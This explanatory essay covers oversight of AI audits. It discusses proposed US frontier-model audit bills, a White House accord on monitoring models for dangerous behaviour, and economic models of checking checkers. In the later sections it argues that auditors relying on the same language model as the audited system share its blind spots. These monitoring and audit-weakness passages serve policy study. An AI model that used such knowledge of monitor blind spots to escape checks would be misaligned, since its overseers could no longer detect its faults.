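The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It covers frontier model developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Twice a year, each would have to hire an "independent verification organization" to judge whether the developer followed the law and whether its safety measures were good enough. The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would license these verifiers.

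To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods. The director would have to find every part of the plan adequate. Under the draft, safety measures are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is the risk of certain kinds of disaster that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. There is no accepted method for weighing a model's benefits against a small chance of such a disaster, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. This would make it hard for the director to tell a lenient verifier from one who simply disagreed.

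The draft is unusually strict about removing verifiers. The director would have to revoke a verifier's licence if it lost its independence, departed from its plan in a way that seriously affected its work, or relied on methods that new technology had made obsolete. The director would also have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe. A verifier that approved a dangerous model could therefore lose its licence, but only if someone discovered the danger.

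The director could also order extra audits to reproduce earlier findings, which would amount to a back-check. However, the developer would arrange these audits. The draft does not require it to use a different verifier, and a back-check is much less useful if the first auditor does it.

Developers would also choose and pay their verifiers, which is hard to reconcile with the demand that verifiers be independent of the industry. Few companies build frontier models, so a verifier might have only three clients. If each paid the same fee, losing one would cost the verifier a third of its income.

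The draft protects verifiers from most lawsuits if a model they approved causes a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, and a verifier that had followed its legal duties and the director's rules would be protected even then. This might persuade good firms to enter a risky business, and make them more willing to state a conclusion than the platform auditors who withheld theirs in the EU. But it would leave the threat of losing a licence as the main reason to be careful. The draft also exempts the audit reports from freedom of information requests, so journalists and researchers could add little pressure.

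The licensing rules would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them. Developers would have up to a year to arrange their first audit, which would leave time for only about five rounds.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), separates two questions that the draft gave to a single verifier: whether a developer follows its own safety framework and whether that framework is any good.

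Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years would need an outside auditor to answer the first question every year. The auditor would need relevant technical expertise. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The bill mentions no licence for auditors, so in practice the developer would decide whether its auditor was qualified. But the developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the report, including the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest among the people who did the audit, so outsiders could at least object to a poor choice.

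Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would need a licensed verifier to answer the second question. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license and oversee the verifiers. The Under Secretary could revoke a licence for material misrepresentation or loss of independence, according to *HR9925*, PolicyRisk's summary of the bill.

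A verifier that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. The GAO, Congress's audit office, would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the AI industry. This would warn Congress if verifiers became too close to their clients, but the GAO could not remove any of them.

The first licensed verifier might not start work until 18 months after the bill became law, or later if no good candidates applied. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence was issued to hire a verifier.

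The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit requirements for catastrophic risks from frontier models. The summary from Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause targets. Developers would follow one set of rules instead of several, but if the federal regulator were weak, there would be no state audit requirements to fall back on.

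Congress has been slow to act. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess it. An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from both and make sure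 that managers fix the problems.

The last layer resembles the board committees that oversee financial auditors, but the accord has no equivalent of the PCAOB to inspect the auditors' work. It creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding but also said that AI companies should police themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety. The board could eventually supervise auditors as well.

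Desai objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could keep its promise by hiring a demanding auditor, and another by paying a firm to review controls that the firm had helped design. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of business ties before work begins, and independent reviews of audit quality. Desai's firm, Schellman, could profit from such requirements, because it would probably meet them and some of its competitors would not. The criticism is still sound. Brundage and colleagues had called for similar disclosure ten months earlier, and a promise to use independent auditors means little if the company can decide what counts as independent.

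None of these American measures would do much for someone rejected by a hiring tool. A licensed verifier could approve a language model under either bill without testing whether it favours applicants of a particular race, because discrimination isn't among the catastrophic risks the bills define. An employer could then use that model to judge CVs, and the only compulsory check for bias might be an audit by an unlicensed firm under New York City's law.

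## Who checks the regulator, and where does the chain end?

State audit offices, courts, parliaments, ombudsmen and journalists all check regulators. Each can correct only some mistakes, and any of them could be careless or corrupt, so every checker may seem to need another one. Economists have worked out several ways to keep this chain short. The public still has to trust somebody, but it can have better reasons for that trust.

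### The argument that the chain never ends

The Roman poet Juvenal thought it useless for a husband to hire guards for his wife, because nobody would guard the guards. Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, took up the problem in a lecture on receiving the Nobel prize in economics. Applied to audits, the argument goes like this:

1. A check is only as good as the person who makes it.
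2. Nobody can rely on a checker, then, unless someone else checks that checker.
3. The chain of checkers must either go on for ever or stop at someone whom nobody checks.
4. It cannot go on for ever, so every audit ultimately rests on blind trust.

Hurwicz observed that people enforce many rules reasonably well, even though "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". This suggests a flaw somewhere in the argument that enforcement requires an endless chain of guardians.

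The first step is only partly true. Suppose an auditor reports that a hiring tool selected 300 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.60. Anyone with the records can check that figure without trusting the auditor. An auditor who finds a fault can often prove it to a sceptic, for example by producing two CVs that differ only in the name but got different decisions. Proving that a tool has no faults is much harder, because the reader has to trust that the auditor looked in the right places, so the auditor's quality matters most when the report is favourable.

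### How often does someone have to check?

The second step overlooks the fact that people behave differently when someone might check their work. Suppose an auditor gains €20,000 in future fees by passing a bad system, but loses €400,000 in fines and lost business if a back-check exposes the false report. Honesty pays, on average, once the chance of exposure is above:

20,000 / 400,000 = 5%

If back-checkers detect every false report they re-examine, the regulator needs to repeat just over 5% of audits. If they detect only half, it has to repeat more than 10%. A small firm might go bankrupt after losing €100,000, so fines above that amount would not deter it any further, and the regulator would have to repeat more than 20% of audits.

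Someone can check the back-checkers in the same way, and several levels of checking take little more work than the first. If auditors carry out 10,000 audits and each level repeats 5% of the level below, there are 500 back-checks, then 25 checks of those, then about one more. The total is about 526 checks, 26 more than the first level alone.

### Testing the checker with planted faults

Someone can also test a checker without repeating the checker's work. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2012) explains the idea with a restaurant. Ann, the owner, is too busy to compare the money in the till with the bills each night, so she pays Bob to do it. He can skip the counting if she pays him a fixed wage, or invent a mismatch if she pays him extra for finding one.

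Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob does not know on which nights she has taken money, so he has to count the till to be sure of his wage.

Suppose the wage is €100 and Bob would give up €10 to avoid counting. If Ann takes money on 20% of nights, counting leaves him with the equivalent of €90 a night, while always reporting "no mismatch" would earn him an average of €80. If she took money on fewer than 10% of nights, he would do better by not counting. With a wage of €1,000, he would do better by counting if she took money on more than 1% of nights. As with fines, a larger sum at stake makes up for less frequent tests.

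Airport security managers similarly test inspectors by adding images of bombs to their X-ray screens and sending people through with hidden weapons. Auditors can test regulators this way too. Rahman lists operations in which staff of the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, made labour complaints to test the Department of Labor's Wage and Hour Division. The state auditors used much the same method when they called New York City's complaints line about hiring tools.

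A regulator could test auditors of hiring tools by setting up an invented employer whose tool marks women down, then hiring auditors to examine the tool. The regulator would already know the right answer, so it would not need a better auditor to judge the results. But it could plant only faults it had thought of. It would also have to change the part of the restaurant deal under which Bob loses his wage if he reports a real theft. That rule does little harm in Rahman's model, where the prospect of Bob's checks stops the staff from stealing, but a real auditor must not lose money for finding a real fault.

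The deal also fails if someone tells Bob which nights Ann has chosen. Rahman acknowledges that such contracts are open to collusion but treats that as a separate problem.

### Guards in a circle, and guards who take bribes

Hurwicz pointed out that a chain of guards can also form a circle. One guard watches the treasure, a second watches the first, and a third watches the second. The first guard then watches the third, so three guards are enough for everyone to be watched.

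Democracies have something like this. Police officers enforce the law on citizens, officials supervise the police, and citizens can vote the officials out. Hurwicz described voters as guardians above all the others. But elections are an imprecise way to correct a regulator, since few people will choose a candidate based on how a city enforces its rules on hiring software.

Guards who watch each other can also agree to ignore each other's misconduct. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that each guard in Hurwicz's circle has some power over the person watching them, which makes such agreements easier.

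Back-checkers can also be bribed. An auditor who stands to lose €400,000 would pay a back-checker nearly that much to keep quiet. If someone else repeats 5% of the back-checks, the penalty for taking the bribe would have to be over €8 million to deter the back-checker. A back-checker facing that penalty could offer almost €8 million to the next person in the chain, who would need to face a penalty of €160 million. The regulator could instead pay back-checkers more than €400,000 for each false report they expose, but this would tempt them to invent accusations, which someone would have to check.

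Strulovici proves a general result of this kind. In the model, each person in a chain can investigate the one before, at some cost and with some chance of missing the truth. If they all care only about money and any two neighbours can strike a corrupt deal, honest checking requires rewards or punishments that grow without limit. Because no real society has unlimited money, some checker in the chain has no reason to be honest. The person they check then has nothing to fear, and the problem spreads back to the start.

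Real regulators can make such deals harder by assigning back-checkers at random, keeping their names secret until the visit, and sending two people who do not know each other. Strulovici notes that using several checkers at each level may make collusion more difficult. The model also leaves out conscience. Strulovici concludes that institutions depend partly on people who behave ethically. Hurwicz made a similar point about people he called "intervenors", such as judges who refuse bribes on principle and have the power to stop others.

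Ambition sometimes leads officials to act against corruption, as conscience would. Hurwicz described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs. Senior judicial officials broke the chain with a sting operation, which helped their own careers. Hurwicz gave no names or dates, so the story shows how self-interest can favour honesty but not how often it does.

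### When two auditors share a blind spot

Even honest checkers add little if they make the same mistakes. Suppose two auditors each miss 20% of the faults in a system. If their mistakes are independent, the second auditor misses 20% of the faults that the first one missed, so together they miss:

0.20 × 0.20 = 4%

If they miss exactly the same faults, they still miss 20% between them, and the second auditor has added nothing.

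Most pairs of auditors will be somewhere in between. Suppose neither auditor can recognise a certain kind of fault, which accounts for 10% of the total. Each also misses one in nine of the remaining faults by chance, which brings the total for each to 20%. Together they miss:

0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9 × 1/9) ≈ 11%

Hiring a hundred more auditors with the same blind spot would still leave 10% of the faults undiscovered.

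Shared blind spots matter more now that auditors use AI. Suppose an employer's language model gives low scores to nurses who trained abroad, and an auditor uses the same model to look for good applicants among those it rejected. The auditor's copy will probably give those nurses low scores too. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that an auditor who shares a model with the audited system is not fully independent of it, whoever pays for the audit. If the system and the auditor each miss 20% of faults independently, the auditor catches 80% of the faults the system missed. If each still misses 20%, but both always miss the same 10% of all faults and their other misses are independent, the auditor catches only 44% of the faults the system missed.

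Using models from different companies helps, but perhaps less than expected. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent judges. That implies a correlation of about 0.44 between the judges' errors, close to that in the example with the 10% blind spot. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.3 independent ones. The judges in the study were rating text rather than auditing systems, so the figure may not apply to audits.

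People also share blind spots. In a 1986 experiment, also cited by Ghanem and Al-Bander, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have with unrelated errors, because some problems are hard for everyone.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading audits from 0 to 3 on three things: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three becomes the overall grade. An auditor appointed by a regulator would get 0 if it used the company's own model to read the system's account of its actions. If a company will not disclose which model it uses, the auditor cannot get more than 1 for technology.

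Ghanem and Al-Bander admit that the single grade can mislead. In their calculations, one kind of internal audit with grade 1 catches more faults in the worst case than an external audit with grade 2, because the internal team shares less technology with the system it audits. The calculations also rest on assumed values. For example, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90% of the faults missed by an auditor from the same model family are ones the system would miss for the same reason. The auditor would then catch only about 10% of the faults that the system missed, but nobody has measured the true figure for audits.

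The basic warning is sound even without exact figures, and auditors can act on it with simple checks. They can calculate an impact ratio with an ordinary program instead of a language model, and have a person reread a sample of the rejected CVs. But audit firms may not know how much their tools affect their work. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a review by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, that found no formal monitoring of this at the six largest firms.

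### Who checks regulators in practice

The table lists the main bodies that check regulators. An ombudsman is an official who investigates complaints about public bodies.

| Who checks | What they can do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| State audit offices | Read a regulator's files, repeat some of its work and publish the results | Usually cannot order changes |
| Courts | Overturn unlawful decisions and sometimes order a regulator to act | Have to wait for someone to sue; often defer to a regulator on technical questions |
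| Parliaments | Question a regulator's leaders; change its powers, budget or duties | Have little time for detail; may weaken a regulator for political reasons |
| Ombudsmen | Investigate unfair treatment and recommend a remedy | Depend mostly on complaints; usually cannot force a remedy |
| Journalists | Reveal failures that officials would rather hide | Cannot compel anyone to hand over files or make changes |
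| Audit offices in other countries | Review the methods of a state audit office | Usually need an invitation; can only advise |

A state audit office is probably best placed to discover that a regulator is not doing its job, because it can look at cases nobody has complained about. New York's Comptroller found potential violations of the hiring-tool law that the city's department had missed, but could not make the department start looking for others.

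Courts are better at correcting a regulator that does too much than one that does too little. A company that receives a large fine, such as the European Commission's €120 million fine against X, knows about it and can afford lawyers. Someone rejected by a biased tool may never learn that a regulator could have stopped it, and may not have the right to sue the regulator for failing to act.

Parliaments can fix problems that no audit office or court can, such as a law without a pass mark or a regulator without enough staff. But the same power lets politicians weaken a regulator that is doing its job well.

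State audit offices review each other, which makes the chain of oversight partly circular. Reviewers from another country know the work and have little to gain from the domestic politics of the country they review. But the office under review usually invites them and agrees with them on what they will examine, and they may share its habits. If both offices judge algorithms mainly by reading documents, neither is likely to suggest testing the algorithms directly.

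A more serious problem is that courts, ombudsmen and many regulators act mainly when someone complains. Rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them, so all of these bodies can miss the same discriminatory tool. Another complaints office would add little, but an inspector who picked employers at random would find different cases, as would a journalist who submitted matched pairs of CVs.

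### Comfort, paperwork and trust

Some critics think more layers of checking can make matters worse. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, described an "audit explosion" in which auditing spread from company accounts to much of public life. He argued that much of this auditing produced comfort and paperwork. Auditors who cannot judge the work itself examine the organisation's system for controlling it, and the organisation learns to produce the records that auditors want.

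Certificates for AI management fit this description well, since a company can earn one without anyone calculating an impact ratio. But the objection does not apply to every extra layer. In Gujarat, the back-checkers measured the pollution again instead of rereading the auditors' reports, and the reform they were part of reduced both false reports and pollution. In *The audit society*, an essay looking back at the book that made the argument, Power (2000) accepted that many of the book's claims needed more evidence.

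The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) observed in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that audited public services, such as schools and hospitals, have to meet targets based on what is easy to measure rather than what accurately shows the quality of their work. A school may switch to an easier exam to raise its results, and a hospital may put quick operations before urgent ones to shorten its waiting list. Similarly, a vendor might adjust its hiring tool until every impact ratio is above 0.8 without making it any better at finding good workers.

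O'Neill also denies that more checking can ever replace trust. She thinks the question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer, because every guarantee is incomplete and "at some point we just have to trust". On this view, the chain has to stop somewhere, but the trust at the end need not be blind. People can have good evidence that a particular auditor is honest and competent, even if they can't prove it.

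In a later lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill said that an audit should help people trust the trustworthy and distrust everyone else. She pointed out that surveys had generally reported falling trust during the decades in which accountability grew. That is weak evidence against audits, because other things changed over the same period and O'Neill herself had argued in 2002 that surveys are a poor guide to whom people really trust. Many people who say they distrust the police, for example, still call them when they are in trouble.

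Her complaint about incomprehensible reports is more convincing. She compares them to medical consent forms, which can protect a doctor from liability even though the patient cannot understand them. A page of impact ratios on an employer's website may likewise satisfy the law without helping an applicant decide whether to trust the tool.

### Letting outsiders repeat the audit

An auditor who publishes enough for others to repeat the work gives people a reason to trust it that does not depend on the auditor's reputation. Publishing also makes bribery harder, because a dishonest auditor who might pay off one back-checker cannot pay off everyone who might download the data.

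For a hiring tool, an auditor would need to publish:

- the number of applicants and the number selected in each group, including people whose sex or race is unknown;
- how the auditor chose the records, and which ones the auditor left out and why;
- the version of the tool and the dates that the audit covers;
- the code or formulas behind every result;
- who chose the auditor, who paid, and who could change the report.

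Ghanem and Al-Bander's own paper shows how this can help. They published the code for their calculations, which anyone can run in under two minutes. Taiko Toeda, who works for a company in Tokyo, ran it and noticed a problem with their claim that auditors who use the same model will always miss a certain share of faults, however many auditors there are. The true share could be anywhere from zero to the figure they had given. In one example, nine auditors together would miss 4.6% of faults if some faults were invisible to all of them, but only 0.9% if some were just harder to find than others. Ghanem and Al-Bander added the correction to their paper. The same doubt applies to the 10% in the example above, which also assumes that some faults are invisible to everyone who uses the same model.

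The list of what the auditor left out matters because accurate records can still mislead. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that monitored public web pages for changes. Of 298 pages whose content had changed, 294 were the same size as before. An auditor who compared only the sizes would have measured every page correctly and still reported only four changes.

Applicants' privacy limits what an auditor can publish. An auditor can release totals for large groups, but totals for a group of three may identify its members, and nobody should publish the CVs. The auditor could give the full records to a few approved researchers who promise to keep them confidential, but the public would then have to trust those researchers.

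Most applicants will never check the figures themselves, but a union, a rival auditor or a newspaper could do it for them and explain the result in plain language. Publishing the figures doesn't guarantee that anyone will check them. The data behind ProPublica's COMPAS audit was public, yet nobody reported the error in it for three years. Outsiders also cannot tell from published totals whether the employer gave the auditor its real records, so someone with the legal power to enter the building and read the originals has to check.
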